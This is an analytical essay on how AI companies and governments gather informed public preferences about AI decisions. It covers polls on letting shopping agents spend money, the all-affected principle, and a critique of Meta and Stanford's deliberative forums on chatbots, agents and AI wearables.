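# Eliciting informed preferences of affected communities about AI development decisions

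## What an informed preference is and how consultations try to obtain one

Since 2023, AI companies and governments have asked members of the public how AI models should behave, which models a company should release and which safeguards should apply. Those who commission these consultations usually want informed preferences, meaning preferences people hold while understanding the facts, options and trade-offs relevant to the decision. Many also want to hear from affected communities, the groups whose interests a decision affects, whether or not their members use the AI system.

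An AI agent is a program that plans and carries out tasks for its user, and a company that builds one for shopping has to decide whether the agent may spend the user's money without asking first. Results from US polls vary widely. ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* (2026) reports that 69% of more than 2,000 consumers would let AI make a purchase they had not individually approved. Gartner (2026) surveyed 322 consumers and found that willingness to let AI make purchase decisions peaked at 11%, for cheap items such as household supplies. YouGov found that 42% of 1,000 Americans were very or somewhat likely to let AI make purchases for them, but 81% of that group would not be comfortable with it spending more than $100 without authorization. In a Visa survey covered by Chain Store Age, six in ten respondents would not let AI spend any amount without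 approval.

Some of this spread must come from the questions. Someone who would let AI reorder batteries and nothing else presumably counts towards the 69%. Some may also come from who commissions or pays for the research. The 69% comes from Croud, a media and creative agency, whose release gave no detailed field dates or margin of error. But even with the same wording and a neutral sponsor, the answer would depend on facts that few respondents know, such as how often the agent orders the wrong item and who bears the loss when it does. According to ConsumerAffairs, Amazon gives shoppers 24 hours to cancel an automated order. A respondent who knows that may well answer differently from one who assumes the money can't be recovered.

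Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) gives an idea of how little people have to go on. Of 4,073 US adults, 64% were somewhat or very uncomfortable with an agent that buys routine products without needing their approval each time. Yet 29% could not say whether they had ever used a financial service in which AI acted for them. Only 1% said that they had, and most of those who explained their answer described ordinary automation such as overdraft protection. The 64% is good evidence of how people feel about the idea. It is much weaker evidence of what they would want from a particular agent with a spending cap and a refund guarantee, and the respondents themselves gave reason to think so: 44% said that full reimbursement for mistakes would make them more comfortable, and 45% said the same of approving each action. (A quarter said that nothing would.)

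### Users, the public and affected communities

All of these polls treat the respondent as a possible user of the agent, but the general public also includes non-users, and an affected community may overlap only slightly with the users. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 72% of US adults had used at least one major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make final decisions without human supervision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. People answer the first question as users and the second as people subject to a system's decisions. Others are affected without dealing with the system at all. A data center can affect its neighbours' electricity bills whether or not they use a chatbot, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans oppose new data centers in their area, while 21% support them.

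If a decision heavily affects 1% of the population, a representative sample of 500 will include about five of those people, and the other 495 will largely determine the result.

The wish to include affected communities rests on the all-affected principle, which holds that people affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray, 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, traces the principle to a maxim of Roman private law in the Justinian Code, "what touches all must be approved by all". Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* gives much the same reason for holding public deliberations on AI.

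The decision itself determines who is affected. If the company lets agents buy freely, small retailers may face a flood of automated orders and returns. If it requires approval for every purchase, those retailers may notice nothing, while people with disabilities that make confirmation screens hard to use lose most of the benefit. Nobody can list the affected people until the outcome is known, after the consultation has ended. The philosopher Robert Goodin proposes including everyone whom any possible decision might affect. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading of the principle, but objects that a rule that includes nearly everybody fails to draw a boundary around the deciding group, which was the principle's purpose. A rival rule, the all-subjected principle, would include those whom a decision binds. *Empowering Affected Interests* (2024) argues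 that neither rule settles membership for every case, because several values justify democratic procedures, including equality, self-determination and security, and their weight varies with circumstances.

The principle also doesn't fix how much say each person should have. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss two criteria. One gives a vote more weight the more the decision affects the voter. The other gives everyone the same total voting power to spread over decisions as they like. A warehouse worker whose job depends on the outcome would outweigh an occasional shopper under the first criterion, but under the second only if she saved up her votes for this decision.

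In practice, the organisers of a consultation decide who counts as affected. A workable rule is to include anyone who stands to gain or lose under at least one of the options being considered. Under this rule, though, dropping an option may also exclude people whom only that option would have affected.

### What counts as informed

The most demanding account equates people's interests with what they would want if they knew everything relevant. Althaus (2003), in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, quotes the political scientist Jane Mansbridge's version, "the preferences that people would have if their information were perfect". Her standard includes the hindsight people would have if they had lived through the consequences of every option before choosing.

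Nobody can occupy that fully informed standpoint, even with unlimited time, because living through one outcome changes the person who is to judge the next. Someone who has let an AI agent run the household accounts for ten years cannot then experience life without it as a person who never had one would. Even if someone could absorb every possible experience, her tastes might change so much that her wishes would have no obvious authority over what her original self should choose. Philosophers including David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised objections of this kind in the 1990s. Still, correcting a false belief that drives a choice brings the choice closer to the ideal, even if the ideal is out of reach.

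On a more modest account, a person is informed if she knows enough for the decision at hand. She is informed about agent spending, for example, when she understands the options, the main risks and who pays for errors, and when other facts she could readily learn would be unlikely to change her mind. Deliberative polling uses roughly this standard. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the method's aim as finding out what a representative sample of the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply. This account also has a weakness, because someone has to decide which facts are enough, and it is often the sponsor or the sponsor's contractor who does so.

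### Four practical tests

An organiser cannot observe whether a person's preference is informed, but can check for four things that should accompany an informed preference: the person has gained knowledge, that knowledge is relevant to the choice, the preference holds when the question is worded or framed differently, and it remains stable over time.

To measure a gain in knowledge, the organiser asks participants the same factual questions before and after they deliberate, and asks a comparable control group that does not deliberate. The control group is needed because news coverage, or the first questionnaire itself, may teach people something. Research reviewed in *DeliberationBench* found measurable gains from deliberative polls. Simpler substitutes, such as asking participants whether they learned anything, are unreliable. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), participants who saw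 a visualization of other people's views reported that they had learned about the topic and that their views had shifted a little. However, their measured support for the policies did not change, and the study had no objective measure of learning.

Opinion change is no better as a proxy. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) found that, between the first and last surveys, opinions moved by 0.73 points among people who prepared for a discussion with AI-guided reflection, 0.76 among those who prepared with a static alternative, and 0.79 in a control condition. No two conditions differed significantly. Without the control condition, an organiser might have attributed the whole shift to the preparation. Opinions did end up closer together in groups that had prepared, but people can also converge on a mistaken view.

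Surveying participants at several points helps to show which parts of a consultation changed their views. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reanalyses a 2017 deliberative poll in South Korea on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The poll surveyed its panel before providing any information, again after presentations and study materials, and again after a three-day deliberative session. An analyst can therefore separate the changes in opinion that came with the materials from those that came with the discussion.

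People can also learn things that have no bearing on the choice. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that the public did not have a good grasp of what AI is or how it works. A lesson on how language models predict the next word would fill some of that gap, but it would not teach a shopper anything about refunds. So the organiser needs to list, before the event, the facts that could change this particular decision, and test participants on those. Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and found that those who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it. This correlation cannot show which piece of knowledge matters, or whether any of it does.

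AI polls have a poor record on robustness. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that results depend heavily on question framing, sampling and timing. *What Do People Really Think About AI?* compares two US polls from 2025. In the Ipsos poll, 42% thought that AI's benefits outweigh its costs and 41% thought the reverse. In the Pew poll, 50% were concerned about AI and 10% were excited. Both may be accurate, but a policymaker who saw only the first would get a very different picture from one who saw only the second. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's environmental impact lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies.

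The usual check is to give random halves of the sample different versions of the question and compare their answers. Both versions need to contain the same facts. If one includes a fact that the other lacks, a difference in answers may reflect learning, which the consultation was meant to produce.

Testing whether preferences are stable over time requires another survey some weeks or months later. Lundgren and Tallberg treat preferences as comparative judgments that are stable enough to guide decisions but still sensitive to context and information, so a change of mind is not in itself a failure. Circumstances may have changed between surveys. Rutgers found that the share of US adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in its latest survey. Some people who opposed agent spending before they had used any AI will now have better grounds for their view, whether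 or not it has changed. A change is worrying when an answer reverts or fluctuates even though nothing relevant has happened.

### Estimating the information effect

Most surveys do not teach their respondents anything. Political scientists, including Althaus, developed a statistical method to compensate for this afterwards. It estimates the information effect, which is the difference between what people prefer now and what they would prefer if they were well informed.

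The analyst starts with a survey that records each person's opinion, demographic group and score on a knowledge quiz. The analyst then fits a model that predicts opinion from group, knowledge and the interaction of the two, so that knowledge can shift opinion in different directions in different groups. Finally, the analyst sets everyone's knowledge to a high level, leaves everything else unchanged, and averages the predicted answers.

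Suppose a survey asks whether agents may spend without approval. Groups A and B are each half the sample, and the numbers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B | Whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support at low knowledge | 60% | 50% | |
| Support at high knowledge | 40% | 50% | |
| Actual support | 56% | 50% | 53% |
| Predicted support if all had high knowledge | 40% | 50% | 45% |

In group A 80% of people have low knowledge, so its actual support is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56%. In B knowledge makes no difference, and support is 50% however knowledge is spread. The two halves average to 53%. With everyone at high knowledge the average is (40 + 50) / 2 = 45%, and the information effect is 45 − 53 = −8 percentage points. Written as an equation, with G equal to 1 for members of A and K equal to 1 for high knowledge, the model is:

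support = 50 + 10G + 0K − 20(G × K)

The last term produces the whole effect.

The model keeps each group at its true share of the population. Counting only the well-informed respondents would mix up the effect of knowledge with who has it. For example, if 80% of B has high knowledge, then four out of five well-informed respondents belong to B, and the combined support among well-informed respondents is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 50 = 48%.

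The method rests on strong assumptions, the biggest of which is that poorly informed members of A would come to think like the well-informed members if they learned more. The two may differ in ways the survey did not record. For example, the well-informed members may work in banking, and their jobs may explain both their knowledge and their caution. Social position is a particular concern because Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs prioritized safety over innovation less strongly than others did. If the model measures status badly, its estimate of the effect of knowledge could partly reflect the effect of status. The quiz must also cover facts that matter to the decision, and each group must contain enough well-informed people to support a prediction. Finally, "high knowledge" can only mean the highest level anyone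 in the sample has reached. If a company has never published its agent's error rate, the model cannot estimate what people would think if they knew it.

Ahlstrom-Vij would take the technique much further with his "modelled democracy", which would keep universal suffrage but pass the votes through a model that simulates what the public would have preferred had it been informed. The assumptions above, though tolerable in a diagnostic tool, are much harder to accept in a system that overrides a vote.

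### Families of method, and how much power they give

Surveys cost the least and reach the most people, but they collect only a few judgments from each person. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that surveys can also be sensitive to wording. Other methods draw a sample of people and have them deliberate. Deliberative polls survey participants before and after they deliberate, while citizens' assemblies and the smaller citizens' panels choose members by lottery and have them write joint recommendations. Stakeholder consultations take input from organisations and people with a declared interest, who tend to be well informed but also to want a particular outcome. Open written comment accepts responses from anyone, so its respondents are self-selected.

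Each family of methods involves a trade-off. The political scientist James Fishkin, who developed deliberative polling, describes a trilemma between political equality, wide inclusion and real deliberation. A mass vote achieves equality and inclusion without deliberation, while a deliberative poll achieves equality and deliberation among a few hundred people. Consultation can also be slow. Tessler and colleagues describe the redesign of the US algorithm for allocating donor kidneys, in which everyone affected was encouraged to share a view and deliberate. Practitioners and patient groups praised the result, but the process took 20 years, and no AI developer is likely to slow its releases to that pace.

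How well a method informs people is separate from how much power it gives them. In 1969 the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein published a ladder of citizen participation with eight rungs. She called the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, non-participation because their real purpose is to let those in power "educate" or "cure" the participants. She grouped the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism because citizens may hear and speak but nothing obliges the powerful to heed them. The top three are partnership, where citizens negotiate the decision; delegated power, where they hold most of the votes on it; and citizen control, where they run the programme themselves.

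A company that surveys shoppers about agent spending and then decides for itself is on the consultation rung, however good its briefing materials. It would be much higher on the ladder if it bound itself not to remove the approval step without a citizens' panel's consent. Much of the current activity is on the lower rungs. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) lists US exercises such as a civic assembly in Snohomish and panels in Utah, and proposes a "People's Constitutional AI Council" that could move from public input toward public oversight. Rose is an advocate who works at IBM and helped to build Meta's consultation programme, and even he presents the council as an idea for the future. Many choices are made without any public participation. The Collective Intelligence Project complains in *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* that decisions about agents' autonomy and oversight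 "are being made by default".

### Information asymmetry, capture and unequal voice

Three distortions can spoil a consultation whose method looks sound on paper.

Information asymmetry exists when one party, here usually the developer, knows facts relevant to the decision that the others do not. For example, the maker of a shopping agent knows its error rate and whether retailers pay for placement, while participants know only what the maker has chosen to disclose. The sign of this is an unanswered question that bears on the decision and that only the developer could answer. Sometimes the gap becomes apparent only later, when a company publishes something it knew during the consultation.

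A consultation is captured when an interested party controls its agenda, its evidence or how its results are used, so that the outcome serves that party. This can happen without bad faith. In *Deciding How to Respond*, Fourie (2025) borrows the term "regulatory gifting" for well-intentioned policies that reshape a regulator's functions to the advantage of the firms it regulates. A well-intentioned consultation can also gradually come to favour an interested party.

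When the agenda has been captured, options are missing, especially the one that would burden the sponsor most. For example, a questionnaire may offer five kinds of spending limit but no way to say that the agent should not handle money. When an interested party controls the evidence, the briefing materials tend to rest on that party's own claims and to have no critics among their writers or reviewers. Control over how the results are used can be detected only afterwards, by comparing the recommendations with what the sponsor did. If the sponsor adopted the ones that matched its existing plans and gave no reasons for dropping the rest, the consultation probably had very little effect on its decisions.

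Unequal voice covers differences in who is invited, who takes part, who speaks and whose words influence the result. Organizers can check for it by comparing the invitation list with the affected population, attendance with invitations, speaking time with attendance, and the final text with what each group proposed. The same groups tend to lose out at each stage, because groups with more time, better coordination or more knowledge of the process can dominate. Tessler and colleagues point out that such groups can dominate even in formats meant to prevent it.

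Ordinary polls can also give people unequal voice, even though everyone in the sample gets one answer. *Opinion Polls, Information Effects and Political Equality* shows that poorly informed respondents choose "no opinion" more often and otherwise answer more randomly. Their answers partly cancel out, so a small group with many well-informed members can shift the overall result. Since informed people tend to be affluent, that result can overstate economically conservative opinion. Analysts can check a poll for unequal voice by comparing the share of "don't know" answers across income and education groups.

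## Deliberative polls paid for by AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Meta first tried public deliberation in 2022, with a pilot on climate misinformation and a forum on bullying in virtual reality. In 2023 it took up generative AI. Meta calls these events Community Forums and runs them with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, directed by James Fishkin. In November 2025 the lab also held an Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents with Meta, Cohere (which develops language models for businesses), Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft.

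| Forum | Subject | Countries | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Chatbots | Brazil, Germany, Spain, US | 1,545 |
| October 2024 | AI agents | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 |
| November 2025 | AI wearables | US, India | 580 |
| November 2025 (Industry-Wide) | AI agents | US, India | 503 |

The figure of 580 people comes from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's detailed reports, which count 319 Americans and 261 Indians. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* and the lab's *AI Wearables* both give 550.

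In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, associate director Alice Siu announced a second Industry-Wide Forum for later in 2026, with more companies taking part. Its results do not seem to have been published by late August, when the lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* still listed only the 2025 forum. Meta's own list of forums did not include one for 2026 as of June.

### How a forum runs

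*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how participants were recruited for the 2023 forum. Meta chose four countries where it has many users. The polling firm YouGov then interviewed about 16,300 adults from its online panels, whose members sign up voluntarily. About a third, 5,476 people, said they would be interested in a weekend of online discussion. Of these, 3,974 received an invitation and the other 1,502 went into the control group. The 1,545 people who deliberated were 39% of those invited and about 9.5% of those interviewed. In the control group, 74% completed the second survey.

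Taking the controls from people who wanted to attend was a good choice, since people who volunteer to spend a weekend discussing chatbots are probably unusual. Participants were still a more committed group, because they had to turn up for two days while controls only had to fill in another questionnaire. YouGov weighted both groups to match the population on characteristics such as age, gender and education, but it could not weight for curiosity about AI.

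In the first survey, participants rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), with a don't-know option, and answered factual questions about AI. They then received briefing materials, vetted by an advisory committee, with arguments for and against each proposal. At the event they joined video groups of 8 to 10 people, according to Meta. Each group discussed the proposals and agreed on questions for a panel of experts, who answered them in a session for all participants. The second survey repeated the ratings and the factual questions. There were 38 proposals on the agenda, so even eight hours of discussion would have left less than 13 minutes for each.

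Participants do not have to agree. They give their final ratings privately, which reduces the pressure to go along with the group. Software moderates the discussion, but unlike the AI mediators in some other consultations, it does not draft a joint position.

The later forums kept this procedure, which the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also uses for public legislation, as in its poll on the Colorado AI Act. The quality of the samples has varied. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) calls the 261 Indians in the wearables forum representative of India's general population, yet 62% of them were men, 45% had a university degree and only 18% lived in rural areas, where most Indians live. Meta says that participants can get help with devices, internet access and childcare. This removes some barriers for people who are invited, but it doesn't help anyone who was never on the panel.

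### What participants learned

Participants in the US and India took the same short test before and after deliberating about AI wearables, which are devices such as camera glasses with a built-in AI assistant. The table combines results from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's US and Indian reports.

| Correct answers | US before | US after | India before | India after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
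| What "frontier AI" means | 51.2% | 78.7% | 57.0% | 74.7% |
| What AI wearables are | 46.1% | 60.3% | 35.2% | 33.4% |
| What a hallucination is | 38.4% | 55.0% | 39.0% | 47.9% |
| How AI models learn | 40.0% | 47.2% | 38.4% | 42.3% |
| What data language models use | 12.0% | 13.4% | 16.6% | 15.8% |

American participants got much better at recognising a description of frontier AI, a term for the most capable general models. Their knowledge of the data that language models use rose by only 1.4 points, which is not statistically significant (P = 0.470). The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab concludes that participants understood terms and framing better, but not necessarily how the technology works. For India, the lab adds that deliberation clarified definitions better than it corrected misunderstandings. Indian participants learned less overall, and after a forum about AI wearables, only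 a third of them could pick the best description of one.

These conclusions are frank, and they matter more than the lab suggests. Someone deciding whether glasses should record continuously needs to know where the footage goes, who can see it and whether the company trains models on it, but not what "frontier AI" means. Participants in neither country improved on the question about data, which comes closest to covering this.

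The scores on that question are odd, though, because random guessing among four or five options would score above 12%. Either many participants shared the same misconception, or the question had several correct answers and the lab gave no credit for partial answers. The 2023 forum suggests that the subject is teachable. Chang and colleagues found that correct answers on training data rose from 27.7% to 41.3% in Germany, but only from 19.5% to 24.4% in the US. They also found that, on questions with a single correct answer, gains coincided with fewer don't-knows, and inferred that participants were acquiring new knowledge more than replacing false beliefs. If so, a weekend may do little for people who arrive confident but wrong about what AI companies collect.

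The 2025 forums added a briefing chatbot that participants could question before the event. The lab gave it only the briefing materials, and it would not answer questions unrelated to them. This guards against invented or slanted answers, but it also leaves the chatbot unable to answer a relevant question, such as how long Meta keeps footage, if the materials don't cover it. A much larger share of participants used the chatbot in India (85.2%) than in the US (56.5%), although the Indian participants learned less. The two samples differ in too many ways for this to show that the chatbot failed. Comparing users and non-users within each country would be more informative, especially if the organisers offered the chatbot to a random half of participants.

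### When fewer people say "don't know"

One proposal was that glasses should work out what to capture but ask the wearer's permission first. In the US, support for it rose from 41.3% to 46.0%. The remaining answers make this rise look less like even a modest success for the proposal.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 41.3% | 46.0% |
| In the middle | 14.4% | 16.7% |
| Oppose | 29.4% | 32.9% |
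| Don't know or no answer | 14.9% | 4.4% |
| Mean rating, 0 to 10 | 5.565 | 5.606 |

All three kinds of opinion grew, because don't-knows fell by 10.5 points and those people had to go somewhere. To remove this effect, divide support by the share of people who gave an opinion:

- before: 41.3 / (100 − 14.9) = 48.5%
- after: 46.0 / (100 − 4.4) = 48.1%

Among people with an opinion, support did not rise. The mean rating also barely changed, moving 0.04 on an 11-point scale (P = 0.865). The people who had made up their minds split in much the same proportions as everybody else.

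This has some value because a weekend that helps poorly informed people form a view also reduces an inequality in ordinary polls, where people who answer "don't know" have less say. But a company that reported a 4.7-point rise in support would be describing an increase in the number of people with an opinion as an increase in agreement.

The same correction can make a change bigger. When the lab asked Americans to imagine a future ten years away in which such glasses are common, support for the permission-asking design fell from 46.9% to 40.5%. Don't-knows fell too, from 11.5% to 5.9%, so among people with an opinion the drop was from 53.0% to 43.0%. (The mean fell by 0.426, which still falls short of statistical significance at P = 0.080.)

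Other changes in the US survey were clearly not just the result of fewer people answering "don't know". Support for the wearer controlling what the glasses process and capture rose from 72.5% to 85.5%, or from 80.6% to 87.2% of those with an opinion. Opposition to glasses that record unprompted rose from 54.7% to 72.7%, and the mean rating fell from 3.115 to 2.352. Some people in the middle, and perhaps some of the undecided, had turned against the idea. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab describes support as consistently low, at 18.2% before and 16.0% after, which understates the shift.

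Indians also turned against glasses that record without being prompted, though they started out much more favorable. Their support fell from 52.5% to 39.4%. (The lab's text gives 29.4%, but its table gives 39.4%, and only that figure adds up to 100% with the other answers.) Only 3.0% of Indians initially answered "don't know", so those answers explain very little of the change.

### Why participants became more positive about AI

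The lab has asked participants in every AI forum run for Meta alone whether AI has positive impacts on their lives. The share who thought so rose in all eleven country samples from 2023 to 2025. The smallest increase was 1.1 points, in South Africa in 2024, and the largest was 11.8 points, in Turkey the same year. In the US sample of 2025 it rose from 38.2% to 47.2%. Americans had become more sceptical since 2023, when the figures were 49.8% and 54.4%, and in 2025 even deliberation did not bring them back to where the earlier sample had started. (The lab's text puts the fall between the two final figures at 9.7 points. It is 7.2.)

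All eleven figures rose, but that doesn't identify a cause. Participants may have learned about benefits they hadn't known of. A fall in don't-knows may also account for part of the increase, but the lab gives no don't-know figures for this measure. If don't-knows in the US sample fell from 15% to 5%, for example, the share among people with an opinion rose from 44.9% to 49.7%, about half the reported increase.

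Some participants also tried the technology themselves. In the 2023 forum, Chang and colleagues found that the share of Americans who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3% between the two surveys, and the share in the other three countries rose by 7 to 12 points. According to Stanford CDDRL, use in Turkey rose from nearly 70% to 84% around the 2024 forum. Using a helpful chatbot might improve someone's view of AI more than any briefing. Goodwill could also play a part. In the US wearables forum, 87% of participants rated the event as valuable, and people who have enjoyed a company's event may view its products more favorably.

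The framing of the briefing materials could also have made participants more favourable, simply by giving more space or better examples to benefits. The evidence is mixed. Agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the US in 2023, an unlikely result of promotional material. In 2025, participants in both countries turned against glasses that record without being prompted, and against having no rules for glasses in public. If anyone slanted the materials towards the commercial interests of a maker of AI glasses, it did not win participants over on those proposals.

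The materials might be slanted more subtly, by presenting AI as beneficial provided that users have enough information and control. That would produce both the general optimism and the specific caution. This position is convenient for the industry, since offering users more settings costs companies less than complying with legal restrictions. Americans ended up close to it, with 67.9% supporting letting people decide for themselves how to use AI glasses in public and 38.9% supporting letting governments decide. But Indians heard similar arguments, and 74.1% of them supported letting governments decide, slightly more than the 71.4% who supported letting individuals decide. To find out whether the materials had this effect, the organisers would have to split a sample randomly in half and give each half a different briefing, one of them written by critics.

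#### What the control groups can tell

A control group can at least rule out explanations that have nothing to do with the forum. The usual calculation, the difference in differences, is the participants' change minus the controls' change. One proposal in the 2023 forum was that chatbots should be as humanlike as possible even if the user is not informed. German participants lowered their rating of it by about 0.69 points, and German controls, who had seen no materials and joined no discussion, lowered theirs by 0.50. The difference in differences is −0.69 − (−0.50) = −0.19, which is not statistically significant. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the participants' entire 0.69-point drop to the deliberation.

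Chang and colleagues made this calculation for 36 proposals in each of four countries. They found significant effects on 7 proposals in Brazil, 8 in Germany, 11 in Spain and 4 in the US, 30 of 144 in total. Chance alone would produce about 7 significant results, so deliberation probably changed some opinions, though not most of them.

The German results need particular care because participants and controls already differed on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event. Five of Germany's eight significant effects were on those proposals, and in all five the gap between the groups narrowed. For example, participants initially rated chatbots that rely mainly on sources from the user's own country 0.7 points lower than controls did, and their ratings then rose by 1.0 point more than those of controls. Deliberation may have caused the narrowing, but groups that differ by chance at first also tend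 to move closer together later.

The most convincing result concerns chatbot memory. In all four countries, participants became less favourable than controls to chatbots that use past conversations without telling the user. The effect was significant everywhere except Germany, and the 1.148-point effect in Brazil was the largest in the study. But participants in Brazil, Spain and the US became significantly more favourable to memory that users know about and can inspect and delete. Deliberation seems to have taught people to distinguish between two versions of the same feature, which is the kind of change an informed preference should show.

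This comparison covers the proposals but not the general question about AI's positive impact, so the eleven rises remain unexplained. The 2024 forum also had a control group, of 1,033 people according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). Stanford CDDRL's summary reports that the groups were balanced at the start but gives no figures for how the controls changed. For the 2025 wearables forum, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab says controls completed both surveys but compares them with participants only at baseline. The same is true of the Indian report. The lab must have the controls' second set of answers, and publishing them would be the easiest improvement.

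### Who set the questions and supplied the evidence

Meta says it considers a subject suitable for a forum when it is significant, difficult and broad. It calls a subject broad if it has several possible solutions and affects a whole category of governance, not just one product. Choosing broad subjects makes the results useful to more people, but it also excludes the most concrete decisions. Participants can say how AI glasses in general should behave, but not whether Meta should release a particular pair, even though their answer to that question would be the easiest to compare with what the company did.

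The wearables questionnaire was written from a customer's point of view. Its proposals on capture refer to "my environment" and "my experience", and all of them concern how much control the wearer should have. The people most affected by recording glasses include bystanders. A representative sample contains many potential bystanders, but they had to answer as wearers. Participants worried about people who might not want to be recorded, and many thought that anyone using the glasses in a shared private space should get consent from the others, but none of the proposals on capture let them vote for that.

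Wording may also have mattered. In the version that asks permission, the glasses "interrupt my experience" to do so. "Check with me first" would describe the same behaviour and sound less annoying.

The organisers appear to have real safeguards. Meta develops the materials with the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab and outside experts, and an advisory committee vets them. For the Industry-Wide Forum, the lab names several reviewers from outside the companies who checked the materials for balance and accuracy, including the Collective Intelligence Project, academics in India, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights organisation. The Collective Intelligence Project says in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that it joined because it was concerned about decisions being made by default.

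The wearables reports mention a "distinguished advisory committee" but don't name its members. The committee also supplied many of the experts who answered participants' questions. That is practical, but it weakens the expert session as a separate check on the briefing, because a committee that missed something there may well miss it again on the panel.

Outside vetting also can't do much about information asymmetry. Reviewers can correct a false statement or ask for a missing counterargument, but they can't add facts that only the company has. Neither wearables report mentions any unpublished evidence from Meta, such as how often prototype glasses record something they shouldn't. The participants therefore weighed general arguments about privacy quite sensibly, but without the error rates they needed to judge how much privacy was at stake.

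The lab has its own interests in these polls. It developed the method, runs the events, co-developed the platform, writes the reports and depends on companies' willingness to take part. Its July 2026 symposium invited papers on strategies to address "obstacles for AI adoption". Helping people to adopt AI is a different aim from finding out whether they want it, and an organiser that pursues both should expect questions about its briefings. In its favour, the lab published the weak knowledge scores and the tables that show its own slips.

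### Who could speak

In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that discussion tends to favour people who already have status. Some citizens are more practised at arguing in the calm, general style that people take to be reasonable, and others are less likely to be listened to even when they make good arguments. She drew on studies of American juries, in which men and people of higher status tended to talk more. Her argument implies that some groups can dominate a discussion even when the participants are a representative sample.

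Later experiments supported part of her case. Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker (2012) had groups of five discuss how to distribute income and measured how long each person spoke. When women were a minority and the group decided by majority vote, women spoke much less than their share. The gap disappeared when such groups had to decide unanimously, or when majority-rule groups contained many women. This suggests that inequality in speech depends partly on the rules, which an organiser can change.

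Stanford's platform manages a queue of speakers, prompts people who have been quiet and intervenes when someone is uncivil. More than 90% of participants in both countries agreed that it gave everyone the opportunity to take part. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much each person spoke, and neither wearables report gives speaking times by gender or education. The platform must be able to record who spoke and for how long, so the lab could presumably publish these figures.

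Without them, one can only look for signs of influence in participants' opinions. If confident speakers had dominated, the others should have moved towards their views. In Spain in 2023, men were about 19 points more in favour than women of letting informed users treat chatbots however they like, including as romantic partners. The gap shrank to 12 points because women moved towards the men's view. In Brazil, men became more supportive of humanlike chatbots while women became less supportive, and the gap grew from 7 points to 14. Chang and colleagues report many such comparisons, so one could easily select examples to support either side.

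In the US wearables forum, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab found significant differences between education groups on one proposal before deliberation and on seven after it. So less educated participants did not simply adopt the views of graduates, but people without a high school diploma made up only 4.3% of the sample, or about 14 people, and no pair of education groups differed significantly when compared directly.

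The platform itself may also have influenced participants. When asked whether it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, 20% of Americans and 50.9% of Indians agreed. If half of the Indian participants really felt steered, that would be a serious problem. But some may simply have tended to say yes. After deliberating, majorities of the Indian sample said that individuals, companies and governments should each decide how people use AI glasses in public, and exactly half said the same of the AI assistant on the glasses. A tendency to agree would also cast doubt on the high support figures from India and on the praise for the event. The lab could test for it by instead asking half the participants whether the platform stayed neutral.

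### What companies did with the results

The clearest effect Meta reports came from a forum on bullying in virtual reality, which preceded the AI forums. Meta says that forum played a direct role in its decision to add "mute assist", a form of automatic speech detection, to its tools for creators of virtual worlds. Outsiders can check that the feature exists, but not whether Meta would have built it anyway.

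The effects of the AI forums are vaguer. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that the findings informed company strategy on chatbot memory and helped a team choose a more neutral default for AI agents. On memory, Meta cites an overwhelming consensus that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users are aware of it. This consensus existed before anyone deliberated. Mean support in the first survey was between 6.87 and 7.88 out of 10 in the four countries, and deliberation raised it significantly only in Spain. Meta would have learned the same thing from an ordinary poll. The forum's contribution was to show that opposition to memory users don't know about grew during deliberation, and the condition about awareness ought to address that opposition.

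Participants in Meta's 2024 forum preferred agents that ask before remembering things and that are open about what they do. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* keeps the conditions about transparency and user control, but it takes the results as broad public support for "a vision for personalized AI" and goes on to mention that "personal superintelligence" is on the horizon. This reading is more favorable to Meta than the results are, because participants answered questions about how agents should behave, which is not the same as endorsing a company's long-term strategy.

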